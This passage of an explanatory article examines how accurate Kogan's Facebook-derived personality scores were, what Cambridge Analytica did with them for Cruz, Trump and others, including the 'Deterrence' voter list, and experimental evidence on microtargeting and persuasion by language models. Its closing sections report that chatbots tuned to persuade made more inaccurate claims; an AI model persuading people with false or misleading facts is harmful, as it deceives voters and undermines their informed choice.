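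Kogan's numbers make sense if he used three bands, such as low, middle and high. At *r* = 0.3, a score would then fall in the correct band 42% of the time. All five traits would be right for 1.3% of people and all five wrong for 6.5%, very close to what he told MPs and senators. With guessing, those figures would be 0.4% and 13%. His statistic is therefore probably true, but getting all five right is a very demanding test, and the scores were about as good as the published research would lead one to expect.

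Kogan also told MPs that the scores were better than a random guess but less accurate than assuming that everyone is average. This too is to be expected at *r* = 0.3. Suppose that predicted and true scores are equally spread out, on a scale where guessing the average for everybody gives a mean squared error of 1. Random guesses then give an error of 2, and predictions with a correlation of 0.3 give 1.4. The predictions do worse than the average because they place many people far from the middle on weak evidence. If GSR had multiplied each score's distance from the average by 0.3, the error would have dropped to 0.91, slightly better than guessing the average. But assuming that everyone is average doesn't help a campaign decide whom to send which message.

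At the Senate hearing, Kogan conceded part of this. Courthouse News' *Cambridge Analytica Quiz Designer Apologizes For Data Mining Role* quotes him saying that the data had value for understanding "general trends over big groups of people", but that "for any one person, it simply doesn't work". That fairly describes a correlation of 0.3. It is less clear that this settles the matter in his favour, as he seemed to think, because an advertising campaign deals with big groups of people.

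Kogan had a reason to play down the accuracy of the data, because he was accused of helping to build a weapon. Cambridge Analytica also had a reason, as it was trying to show that it had gained nothing from the GSR data. Its spokesman called the data "virtually useless" on the day Kogan testified to MPs, Verdict reported. No outside body has published a test of GSR's scores against people's real questionnaire answers. The figure of 0.3 is still believable, because it agrees with many studies by researchers unconnected to the case.

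### SCL/CA's own models

SCL/CA also built its own models from Kogan's data and the voter and consumer records it already held. These models predicted party leanings and political views as well as personality. After examining the company's servers, the ICO reported that the models had some success with people whose data was used to build them, but that their accuracy on new people was "likely much lower".

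Kosinski and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their model on people left out of the fitting. A flexible model can nearly memorise the people whose data was used to fit it. SCL/CA's staff also tried many types of model on each set of data and looked for the one with the most accurate predictions. A model chosen this way will look better than it is unless somebody then tests it on new data. The regulator gave no figures and wrote "likely", so its finding is an expert judgement that doesn't show how bad the models were. The finding also covers only SCL/CA's models, not the scores that Kogan delivered, although people often quote it as if it covered both.

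The ICO found from internal messages that some people at the company also doubted how accurate or reliable the processing was. They worried about the difference between what the company was telling the public and what it could do.

### Language models

Kogan needed hundreds of thousands of questionnaires because his model had to learn from scratch what each like indicated about personality. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have already learned from enormous amounts of text how people write, and can rate someone's personality from their posts without being trained for that task.

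*Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) tested how well two models released in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, could infer personality from Facebook posts. The researchers collected two years of posts from 1,214 Italian users, most of them aged 25 or under. Each prompt described the Big Five traits, listed one user's posts in date order, and asked for a rating from 1 to 7 on each trait, without giving any examples of correctly scored posts. The researchers ran each prompt ten times, averaged the ratings, and compared them with the users' scores on a ten-question personality test.

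With both models and both years combined, correlations between the ratings and users' own answers ranged from 0.13 for neuroticism to 0.23 for extraversion. After correction for measurement error, the range was 0.18 to 0.31. By the formula above, the uncorrected correlations would put about 54 to 57% of people in the correct half. The models also systematically rated people as less agreeable and less conscientious than they rated themselves.

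This result is weaker than the 2013 predictions from likes, but the test was harder in some ways. The personality test had only two questions per trait, so the scores the models had to predict were noisier. The researchers also removed the effects of age and sex, which Kosinski and colleagues did not do. Likes reveal age and sex so well that some of the 2013 models' success with personality may have come from identifying young women, for example, and assigning them the average personality of young women.

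GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are old models by the end of 2026, so these results are a poor guide to what the best current models can do. Still, there is some reason to doubt that a more capable model would do far better on the same posts. The two models' ratings correlated with each other at 0.58 to 0.83, much more strongly than with the users' own. Perhaps both models had already picked up most of the relevant information, and people's posts don't reveal much about how they would answer a personality test. Or perhaps both had learned the same stereotypes about what an extravert sounds like, in which case a better model could still improve on them.

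Predicting personality from Facebook activity has become cheaper, but it is less clear that it has become more accurate. Kogan needed a large paid survey to build a model. Marengo and colleagues produced their ratings from users' posts alone and used a questionnaire only to check them, so anyone willing to skip that check could have produced the same ratings without it.

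## What did Cambridge Analytica do with the profiles?

SCL/CA merged Kogan's data into a large database of American voters, used it to predict their politics and personality, and sorted them into groups that campaigns could target with advertisements. It sold some version of this service to Republican candidates in 2014, to Ted Cruz and to Donald Trump. Nobody has established whether Kogan's data helped to choose any particular advertisement for Trump. The company played almost no part in the Brexit referendum.

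### The Information Commissioner's investigation

Most of the evidence about the company's inner workings comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). It began investigating in May 2017, after the Observer alleged that Cambridge Analytica had worked for Leave.EU, one of the groups campaigning for Britain to leave the European Union. According to the ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018), more than 40 investigators at times worked on the case full-time. On the night of 23 March 2018, investigators searched Cambridge Analytica's premises for seven hours. They found passwords on Post-it notes on the office walls and, at one location, servers that had been disconnected and physically damaged.

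The investigators reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, reported the results to a parliamentary committee in a letter of October 2020. In the letter's second annex, the ICO explained how its staff had used emails, contracts, invoices, code and data to reconstruct what the company did. They concentrated on political work connected with Kogan's data and largely left aside the company's commercial clients.

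### How much data did it have?

SCL/CA bought most of its data. American campaigns can obtain lists of registered voters, and data brokers sell details such as people's magazine subscriptions, estimated income, car ownership and religion. The ICO did not find a complete list of what the company held, but it found evidence of these datasets as of September 2015:

| Dataset | People covered | Data points per person |
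|---|---|---|
| Voter files (L2 and DataTrust) | 160 million | about 50 |
| Consumer data (Acxiom and Infogroup) | 160 million | about 500 |
| Consumer data (DataTrust) | 100 million | 3,000 |
| Facebook likes | 30 million | 570 |
| Psychographic data | 30 million | 10 |

The company promised in its marketing material "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans". A data point is a single fact or estimate about someone, such as their age or whether they own a home. The ICO thought the claim "may have been an exaggeration".

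The table suggests that it was a large one. Someone who appeared in all five datasets would have about 4,130 data points, and at most 30 million people could have appeared in all five. Someone who appeared only in the first two would have 550. The five datasets together contain about 405 billion data points, roughly a third of the 1.15 trillion that the company's claim implies. The ICO also cited an estimate of just over 130 billion for the data the company bought, which would make the shortfall larger. The inventory included smaller items, such as 80,000 detailed surveys about the Republican primaries, but these would not come close to making up the difference.

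The number of data points is also a poor measure of how much a company knows. Most of the 570 Facebook data points, for example, were probably yes-or-no answers about the roughly 500 pages that SCL/CA had asked GSR to check. For most people, nearly all of those answers would have been no.

### From a database to an advertisement

After GSR and SCL/CA matched Kogan's data to voter records, a single record could contain a voter's ID number, address and age, along with predictions of their personality, how often they voted and whether they leaned Republican or Democratic. SCL/CA's analysts then scored everyone in the database, not only the 30 million voters in Kogan's data, on partisanship and other attributes. Some of this work focused on likes for particular pages or subjects, including gay rights, the Bible and the National Rifle Association.

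The analysts mostly used standard open-source libraries, which are free collections of ready-made code for tasks such as prediction. The ICO saw no sign of proprietary technology. A competitor could have downloaded the same tools, but would not have had Kogan's data.

The scores allowed the company to pick out clusters of similar voters. AggregateIQ, the Canadian contractor, did much of the advertising to them. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of AggregateIQ Data Services Ltd* (2019) describes the process. Someone first searched the database for people with chosen characteristics, which could include personality scores, and produced a list of names and email addresses. AggregateIQ uploaded the list to Facebook, which matched it to user accounts and showed the advertisement to those people, called a "custom audience". AggregateIQ could also ask for a "lookalike audience"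 of other users whom Facebook judged similar to the people on the list.

Facebook then reported how many times people had seen and clicked on the advertisement, but not which people. For a lookalike audience, Facebook selected people mainly through its own profiling, and the advertisement could reach people SCL/CA knew nothing about. AggregateIQ said it never received Kogan's raw Facebook data, but the Canadian investigators found documents showing that the company knew it was using voters' personality scores.

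### The 2014 midterm elections

SCL/CA first used this system in the American congressional elections of November 2014. AggregateIQ built a program for it called Ripon, which could produce lists of voters for advertising. Ripon also helped volunteers canvass by planning their walking routes, providing talking points and letting them record who supported the candidate. On 24 October, eleven days before the vote, SCL paid Facebook about $270,000 for advertising through an AggregateIQ account.

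Much of the evidence about individual campaigns is in the *First General Counsel's Report*, which lawyers for the Federal Election Commission, the American campaign-finance regulator, wrote in December 2018. They were considering complaints that Cambridge Analytica's foreign staff had illegally taken part in campaign decisions. Their report collects press investigations, leaked company documents and the campaigns' replies, so it mostly records allegations and denials.

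The clearest example of psychographic targeting in 2014 was Cambridge Analytica's work for John Bolton, a former diplomat who later became Trump's national security adviser. Bolton's super PAC, a political group that can raise unlimited money but may not coordinate its spending with candidates, paid the firm more than $1.1 million over the 2014 and 2016 elections, according to Fortune's *Watchdog Alleges Cambridge Analytica Violated Election Law* (2018). The firm advised on six 30-second advertisements in very different styles. The one for voters its models rated conscientious and agreeable had upbeat music and showed Bolton outdoors on a bright day, talking about leaving a safer country to "our children".

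Bolton's group later denied that Cambridge Analytica had supplied scripts or lists of voters to target. According to the Federal Election Commission's *Second General Counsel's Report* of August 2021, the group's director said in a sworn declaration that another contractor had written the messages and used Cambridge Analytica's analysis to see how they "might resonate with certain generic personality types". Even by this account, personality scores played some part in the advertising.

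Cambridge Analytica's work for Thom Tillis, who was running for the Senate in North Carolina, looks more like conventional microtargeting. The firm's models identified a sizeable group of voters who cared about foreign affairs, and the campaign shifted its attention from state education policy to the terrorist group ISIS. A campaign can do that without personality scores. Tillis won, and the firm advertised its role on its website, according to PBS's *N.C. Democratic Party files complaint against Sen. Tillis, state GOP*. His campaign said that it bought only targeting data and made all its own decisions.

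Cambridge Analytica wrote in an internal report that it had "effectively managed the campaign in its entirety" for Art Robinson, a candidate for the House of Representatives in Oregon, because it had found no professional campaign team when it arrived. Robinson said that he had made all the decisions himself. The firm had reason to overstate its role, and its clients had reason to play it down once they faced a legal complaint.

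### Ted Cruz

Cambridge Analytica had a bigger role in Cruz's presidential campaign. Mother Jones, an American magazine, reported that the firm ran the whole data and digital operation and placed 12 employees at the headquarters in Houston. The magazine described internal memos that divided possible Cruz voters into four personality types: "timid traditionalists", "stoic traditionalists", "temperamental" people and "relaxed leaders". The memos contained advice on how to talk to each type about issues like abolishing the federal tax agency or stopping the nuclear deal with Iran.

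The Cruz campaign told the Federal Election Commission that its contract limited the firm to technical and advisory services and left the final say over messages to the campaign. The memos are consistent with this, since they gave advice. Kogan's data probably contributed to the four types, because GSR had delivered the last of it by May 2015 and the firm still held it that September, while working for Cruz. But the campaign was reportedly disappointed with the firm's early results, and kept the firm on partly because it was too late to replace so many of its digital staff.

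### Donald Trump

Trump's campaign hired Cambridge Analytica after the 2016 primaries. According to the New York Times, the firm designed audiences for online advertisements, modelled turnout, bought $5 million of television advertising and helped decide where Trump should travel. Nix claimed a much larger role in Channel 4's undercover film, saying that his company "did all the research, all the data, all the analytics, all the targeting".

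Nix later withdrew this in an affidavit for the Federal Election Commission, calling his recorded statements hyperbole. In another affidavit, his colleague Mark Turnbull said that his own statements ranged from "simple puffery" to "outright fabrications". The Trump campaign agreed that the claims were untrue and said that the firm was just a commercial vendor. The retractions are not much more reliable than the original boasts, which Nix and Turnbull made to win a customer, because by the time they retracted them the boasts had become evidence that foreigners had helped to run an American campaign.

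There is better evidence that the campaign had psychological profiles of voters. In 2020 Channel 4 News obtained a leaked database from the 2016 campaign. SBS's *Trump campaign worked to deter black voters to win last election* reports that the database sorted voters into categories such as "Closed", "Thinker" and "Adventurer", based on psychological analysis by Cambridge Analytica. The ICO also found signs that the company had used models based on predicted personality with data from the Republican National Committee, which worked with the firm on Trump's digital campaign.

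It is harder to say whether any of this came from Kogan. Employees were deleting some of his data from the company's systems in April 2017, so it was still there during the campaign. In its 2018 report, the Information Commissioner's Office wrote that the company had built models from the data and used them in its political targeting in the United States. By 2020 it was more cautious about the Trump campaign. It suspected that somebody had used at least some of the data, or models based on it, in the 2016 presidential election, but it had "not been possible to determine" from the digital evidence whether any specific GSR data went into any specific part of a campaign.

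These statements are consistent because the investigators could see Kogan's data going into the database and new scores coming out, but could not trace a score to an advertisement that a voter saw. The company had mixed its data so thoroughly that it would be surprising if Kogan's had no influence on the work for Trump. Whether it made that work more effective depends on how well personality targeting persuades people.

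### The voters marked "Deterrence"

The leaked database held details of almost 200 million Americans. In 16 battleground states, an algorithm had sorted millions of voters into eight groups for online advertising. One group, which had little to do with personality, was called "Deterrence". Trump's chief data scientist had publicly described its members as people the campaign hoped "don't show up to vote".

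In *Revealed*, a September 2020 report for Channel 4 News, Rabkin, Basnett and colleagues counted 3.5 million Black Americans in the "Deterrence" group. Black people made up 32% of Georgia's population but 61% of its "Deterrence" voters. In Wisconsin the figures were 5.4% and 17%. A Channel 4 News follow-up the next month, also titled *Revealed*, reported that the campaign had given the label to almost 700,000 Black voters in Florida, 40% of the total.

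The algorithm could have produced these figures without using race. Black Americans vote heavily for Democrats, so a model that looked for likely Clinton supporters who might be persuaded to stay at home would disproportionately select Black voters. But the campaign could easily have seen whom it was selecting. Jamal Watkins of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, told Channel 4 that his group used similar data to encourage people to vote, never to work out whom to keep at home.

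Trump's people denied acting on the label. According to The Washington Post's *Cambridge Analytica and the RNC suppressed Black voters in 2016* (2020), an aide who had handled the data said the campaign never used the material. Brad Parscale, the campaign's digital director, had earlier said he was "nearly 100 percent sure" that it had not targeted African Americans. Rabkin and colleagues had seen a confidential Cambridge Analytica document that contradicts Parscale. It recorded that the campaign spent $55,000 in Georgia targeting African Americans with a video in which Hillary Clinton used the phrase "super predators", which she had applied to Black youths. Cambridge Analytica's descriptions of its own work deserve some suspicion, but a spending figure for one state is a much more ordinary claim than those Nix made on film.

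The document does not show that the video went specifically to people in the "Deterrence" group. Facebook had no public archive of political ads in 2016, and many of the campaign's nearly six million ad versions could disappear from users' feeds once it stopped paying for them. Only Facebook or the campaign could show who saw which ads, and neither had released the records.

### The Brexit referendum

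The ICO's investigation started with an allegation that Cambridge Analytica had worked with Leave.EU, which was mostly wrong. Both had said publicly that they worked together, and Brittany Kaiser, one of the firm's directors, appeared at a Leave.EU press conference in November 2015. But when the ICO demanded evidence, both said they had only held preliminary talks. Leave.EU listed four meetings, the last of them in January 2016, when the firm presented a proposal. The plan lapsed when a different group, Vote Leave, became the official campaign.

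In 2020 the ICO confirmed that Cambridge Analytica had not been involved in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries about data from UKIP, a party that wanted Britain to leave the EU. In an annex to its letter, the ICO added that the company appeared to have done "a limited amount of work for Leave.EU" analysing UKIP's membership data. This work did not involve data from Facebook or GSR, and Kogan's data on American voters would have been useless in a British referendum. The investigators also found signs that SCL and GSR had planned in 2014 to target British voters in the same way, but apparently they never did.

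AggregateIQ worked on the referendum under its own arrangement with Vote Leave, running 218 Facebook advertisements aimed at lists of email addresses. Facebook compared the target audience with the accounts affected by Kogan's app and found no more overlap than would be expected by chance.

### Objections to the investigation

Ian Lucas, a former Labour MP, had sat on the parliamentary committee that questioned Denham in 2019. In *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions*, Lucas (2020) complained that she had promised the committee a full report but sent a letter of limited scope. The letter did not mention the "Deterrence" voters, although Channel 4 had broadcast its findings only days earlier. Lucas also thought the ICO had believed AggregateIQ too readily. Facebook had initially indicated that Vote Leave and another pro-Brexit group, BeLeave, shared three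 target audiences. The ICO accepted AggregateIQ's explanation that a junior employee had made an error and corrected it the next day.

Lucas had a point about the letter's scope, but he overstated his case elsewhere. He wrote that the ICO had "finally confirmed" the use of unlawfully obtained Facebook data to support Trump, but the ICO had said only that it suspected this. He also claimed that no informed person had ever alleged a connection between Cambridge Analytica and the Leave campaigns, although the Observer had alleged one in 2017.

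A more serious limitation is that several senior figures refused to talk to the investigators, who could read emails and code but often could not ask the people who wrote them what they meant. Nix and Kogan both declined interviews under caution, in which answers can become evidence in a prosecution, though Kogan did give his account to Parliament and the US Senate.

No other public body has been able to check the ICO's reading of the evidence against the seized records. Lawyers for the Federal Election Commission asked for the records in 2019, but the ICO replied in March 2020 that it had no legal power to share them. The lawyers also wrote to Christopher Wylie, but reached a different man with the same name. In August 2021, the lawyers recommended closing the case. By then the ICO had begun returning the company's equipment to its administrators and destroying data and models where it thought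 this necessary.

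## Does targeting by personality change votes?

No experiment has shown that matching a message to someone's personality changes how they vote in a real election. Experiments suggest that it can help sell cosmetics and phone games, and that people rate political advertisements as slightly more persuasive when the wording suits their personality. In broader tests of political persuasion, a single advertisement has little effect, and tailoring it adds between nothing and a modest amount.

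### Cosmetics, crosswords and a bubble game

The best-known evidence in favour is *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), for which Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran and analysed three Facebook campaigns for real products. Their group included David Stillwell, whose myPersonality app had already linked people's likes to their personality test scores.

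Facebook let advertisers select people by interest but not by personality. The researchers used the myPersonality data to work out the average personality of the people who liked each page, then picked the pages with the most extreme averages. Fans of "Stargate" and "Computers" tended to be introverts, and fans of "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverts. An advertiser who selected Stargate fans was therefore targeting a somewhat introverted audience, using only one like per person.

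In the first study, a British beauty retailer advertised to women aged 18 to 40. Designers made five advertisements for extraverts and five for introverts, and the researchers showed both kinds to both audiences. Women who saw an advertisement that matched their audience's personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something, but no more likely to click.

The second study advertised a crossword app to Americans and matched the advertisements to their openness instead of their extraversion. Matching raised both clicks and installs, but the extra installs all came from people low in openness. People high in openness installed the app slightly less often when the advertisement matched, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

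The third, simpler study used a company's existing ad campaign for a bubble-shooting game. The campaign targeted people who liked similar games, and this audience turned out to be introverted on average. The researchers compared the company's excitable standard text with a calmer one: "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" The calmer text did better. This is weaker evidence about matching ads to personality, because the campaign didn't test both texts on an extraverted audience, and the calmer text might have been better for everyone. The researchers reported further checks suggesting that this was not the whole explanation.

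The gains look very different in relative and absolute terms. These rates come from dividing the purchases or installs in each study by the number of people reached:

| Product | Result per million people, matched | Result per million people, comparison | Relative gain | Extra per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetics (purchases) | 151 | 98 | 54% | 53 |
| Crossword app (installs) | 6,610 | 5,070 | 30% | 1,540 |
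| Bubble game (installs) | 3,740 | 3,240 | 15% | 500 |

The "50% more purchases" figure therefore amounts to 53 extra buyers for every million women who saw the advertisement. That can still be worthwhile, since the retailer paid about £8 in advertising for each sale from a matched advertisement and £10 to £16 for each sale from a mismatched one.

This kind of psychographic targeting also did not require a campaign to hold data on any individual voter, let alone 30 million. A campaign that knew which likes went with which traits could have used Facebook's ordinary advertising tools to reach people with those likes.

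### Who decided who saw which advertisement?

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected, in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, that these were not properly randomised experiments. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign messages at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike. On Facebook, the advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's software selects who in that audience sees each advertisement, favouring people it predicts will respond.

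Two advertisements aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different people, a problem that advertising researchers call divergent delivery. Suppose Facebook showed the lively cosmetics advertisement mostly to students and the quiet one mostly to women in their thirties. If women in their thirties buy more cosmetics online anyway, the quiet advertisement will look more persuasive than it is.

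The advertisements in the crossword study were delivered unevenly. In the audience low in openness, the matching advertisement reached 18,210 people and the mismatched one only 8,926. The two groups may have contained different kinds of people, although the uneven delivery doesn't prove it.

The researchers replied that Facebook's algorithms were "highly unlikely" to explain their results. In the original paper, the effects remained after controlling for age and, in the crossword study, gender. The pattern in the cosmetics study also supports them, since introverts bought more after the introverted advertisements and extraverts bought more after the extraverted ones. Software that was good at finding shoppers would have raised sales in all four combinations of audience and advertisement, so to produce this pattern by itself, it would have had to find better shoppers specifically for the matched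 advertisements.

However, Facebook could have selected who saw each ad using differences between people that the researchers could not see. Controlling for age does not rule this out. The effect of matching ads to personality is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and a figure like 54% may partly reflect Facebook's selection.

### How much does political persuasion achieve?

Voters in a presidential election often have a lifelong loyalty to the rival party and have heard about the candidates on the news every night for a year. This makes them harder for an advertiser to persuade than someone choosing a lipstick, who usually has no such loyalty or exposure.

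*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments in which American campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters, for example by visiting, phoning or mailing them. The best estimate of the effect on vote choice in general elections was zero. Campaigns had more success in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. They could also sway people months before a general election, but the effect faded. On this evidence, Cambridge Analytica had a better chance of helping Ted Cruz in the Republican primaries than Donald Trump in the general election.

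In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context…*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race in 59 randomised experiments with 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The average effect on vote intention was under one percentage point and too small to distinguish from zero.

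The advertisements had similarly small effects on Democrats, Republicans and independents, in battleground states and elsewhere, and whether the message was an attack or positive. This matters more for targeting, which depends on people reacting differently to different messages. If one advertisement moves extraverts by two points and introverts not at all, and another does the reverse, each moves an evenly mixed audience by one point. Showing each group the advertisement that works on it then moves everyone by two. But if both advertisements move everybody by one point, data about the audience cannot improve the result.

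*How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. The advertisements differed somewhat in how persuasive they were, but general theories of persuasion were a poor guide to which worked best. A campaign can therefore gain something without psychological profiles, by testing several advertisements on a sample of voters and running the most persuasive one.

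Average effects can hide differences between groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* argues that research on digital platforms often neglects the particular groups that campaigns target. It cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect on turnout but affected some groups differently from others. Still, these effects were small enough to suggest that a big digital campaign would only modestly change the mix of people who vote.

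### One attribute or many?

The most direct test of political microtargeting without language models is *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* by Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023). In the first phase, according to MIT News' *Study*, more than 23,000 people either watched one of many video advertisements or read only basic information about a policy. The policies were a universal basic income and the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill. From the results, the researchers learned which advertisements worked best, and for whom.

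In the second phase, more than 5,000 new participants saw the best advertisement overall, a random one, or one that a computer model had chosen for them using one to four of their characteristics. The characteristics included party, age, ideology and moral values. A control group again saw only the basic information.

Targeting on a single characteristic was up to 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best advertisement. Adding more characteristics brought no further gain. The benefit varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that modelled a less common kind of campaign.

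The result supports ordinary targeting but undermines Cambridge Analytica's sales pitch. The firm advertised thousands of data points per person, but in this experiment targeting voters on one useful fact about them worked as well as targeting them on four. American campaigns could already buy or estimate voters' party leanings, so personality scores were worth paying for only if they improved on targeting by party, not just on sending everyone the same advertisement.

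David Rand, one of the researchers, also pointed out that a shop learns within days who bought the product and can keep adjusting its targeting, whereas a campaign rarely finds out whether an advertisement changed anyone's vote.

*Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) reports a smaller test during the 2020 election, in which a trained model chose among five advertisements attacking Joe Biden. Targeting made a difference among voters without a party allegiance, but not among partisans. This fits the general pattern that people who have already chosen a side are harder to persuade.

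### When a language model writes the message

Cambridge Analytica's clients had to pay people to write and film each version of an advertisement, so in practice they could make only a few. A large language model can write a new message for each voter in seconds. This removes one of the main practical obstacles to microtargeting and has made it easier to study.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) recruited 8,587 Americans online for *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* and asked them for ten facts about themselves, such as age, religion, occupation and party. OpenAI's GPT-4 then wrote a 200-word argument on one of four issues for each participant outside a control group, which read nothing. The argument was either tailored to between one and nine of the participant's real attributes, tailored to false attributes, or generic.

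Generic arguments moved support by 6.20 percentage points on average, correctly tailored ones by 4.83, and wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. The difference between generic and correctly tailored arguments could be due to chance, but generic arguments were clearly more persuasive than wrongly tailored ones. Giving GPT-4 more attributes to tailor to did not reliably make its arguments more persuasive.

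Hackenburg and Margetts suggested that the same argument for a policy may work best for most people. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have had a crude idea of what, say, a religious Democrat in her fifties believes, and written something that sounded like a stereotype. A better model could avoid the stereotypes, but it couldn't change which argument works best. In *Nano-targeting or mass appeal?* (LSE Impact Blog, 2025), researchers on climate messaging argued that campaigns can shift opinion with messages that suit the majority.

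None of those ten attributes was a personality trait. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested something much closer to what Cambridge Analytica advertised. In two studies, 440 and 804 British participants rated the persuasiveness of ten real political advertisements from Facebook and completed a questionnaire on openness. A computer model scored how well each advertisement's wording would appeal to open people. Participants found an advertisement less persuasive the further its score was from their level of openness.

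The researchers then asked two language models to rewrite advertisements for people high or low in openness, and tested each model's versions on about 800 people. Matching the advertisements to people's openness had a small effect with ChatGPT's versions. The effect was even smaller with the older GPT-3's versions, and narrowly missed statistical significance.

Simchon and colleagues called the effects small but argued that they could matter at scale. In a simulation, matching advertisements to personality persuaded an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000. Someone counted as persuaded if their rating of the advertisement rose past the middle of a five-point scale, whether or not they changed their mind about a party or their vote. The figure can't sensibly be read as votes either, because it is larger than the whole effect on vote intention that Coppock and colleagues found for watching a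 presidential advertisement.

Other experiments have found similar advantages for personality matching. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), messages that ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than non-personalised ones, across seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three more studies, of political advertisements. People found advertisements matched to their personality more persuasive, even when a pop-up warned them that they might be targeted in this way.

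### When the model can answer back

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can respond to a particular person's objections. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 Americans debated a political or social question online for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a side to argue. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

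GPT-4 with this information did best. Participants who debated it had 81% higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent than those who debated a human without the information. The 81% is an increase in odds, not the share of people convinced. On a five-point scale of agreement, GPT-4 with the information moved people about 0.36 points further than a human opponent did. Without the information, GPT-4 did not clearly beat the humans, and having the information did not help the humans.

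This is the strongest evidence that personal data makes persuasion more effective, but it is imprecise. Only 150 people debated the informed GPT-4, and the true increase in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%. The advantage over GPT-4 without the data was only just statistically significant. On topics where people already held strong opinions, which are the most like a presidential election, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between the informed model and a human opponent.

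*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a far larger study, separated the effect of personal data from other things that might make a chatbot persuasive. In total, 76,977 British adults took part in experiments with 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues in conversations averaging nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their answers with those of people who had no such conversation.

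| Change | Extra movement in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Personal data about the participant | 0.43 |
| A model trained with ten times the computing power | 1.59 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Training for persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| A conversation in place of a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 |

Each row has its own baseline, so the figures shouldn't be added together. For "training for persuasion", the researchers trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict which replies change minds, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 possible replies each time. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be equal in size, and differed mainly in how OpenAI trained them after the initial stage.

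Personal data increased persuasion the least. The researchers tried supplying it in three ways, including people's own explanations of their views, and none increased persuasion by as much as one point. The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of information. One model made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when given this instruction, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Techniques based on psychological theory, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

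*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports experiments in which chatbots argued for political candidates. Before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points. These effects are larger than those of typical video advertisements. The chatbots relied mostly on factual claims and evidence, some of it wrong, rather than on sophisticated psychological techniques.

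By 2026, language models could beat expert human persuaders in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, top performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. Political campaigns reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. The comparison with debaters shows how good AI has become at arguing, but it doesn't measure how much personal data contributes. The experiments on older models also don't establish what a current one could do with such data.

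### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers comparing tailored messages with different things. In Hackenburg and Margetts' study, correctly tailored messages moved people 1.7 points more than wrongly tailored ones but 1.4 points less than generic ones, though neither difference was statistically significant. The cosmetics and crossword studies compared matched advertisements with mismatched ones, and Simchon and colleagues measured how ratings fell as the mismatch grew. A campaign's usual alternative to a well-matched message is a good general one, which is harder to beat than a badly matched one.

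Studies also differ in how small an effect they could detect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, on immigration and on what schools teach. GPT-4 gave participants a generic or tailored message, argued with them, or interviewed them in a way meant to help them persuade themselves. Most of these approaches shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and tailoring made no clear difference. But the experiments could not reliably detect differences below about 1.5 points, so they could easily have missed a gain of 0.43. The two teams' results on tailoring are therefore compatible.

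The results are harder to reconcile on conversation, which did not clearly help in Argyle and colleagues' experiments but added around three points in Hackenburg and colleagues'. This may be because Argyle and colleagues deliberately kept the arguments much the same across messages and conversations. If conversation persuades mainly because it lets the model present more facts, keeping the arguments the same would remove most of its advantage. The experiments also used different models and conversations of different lengths.

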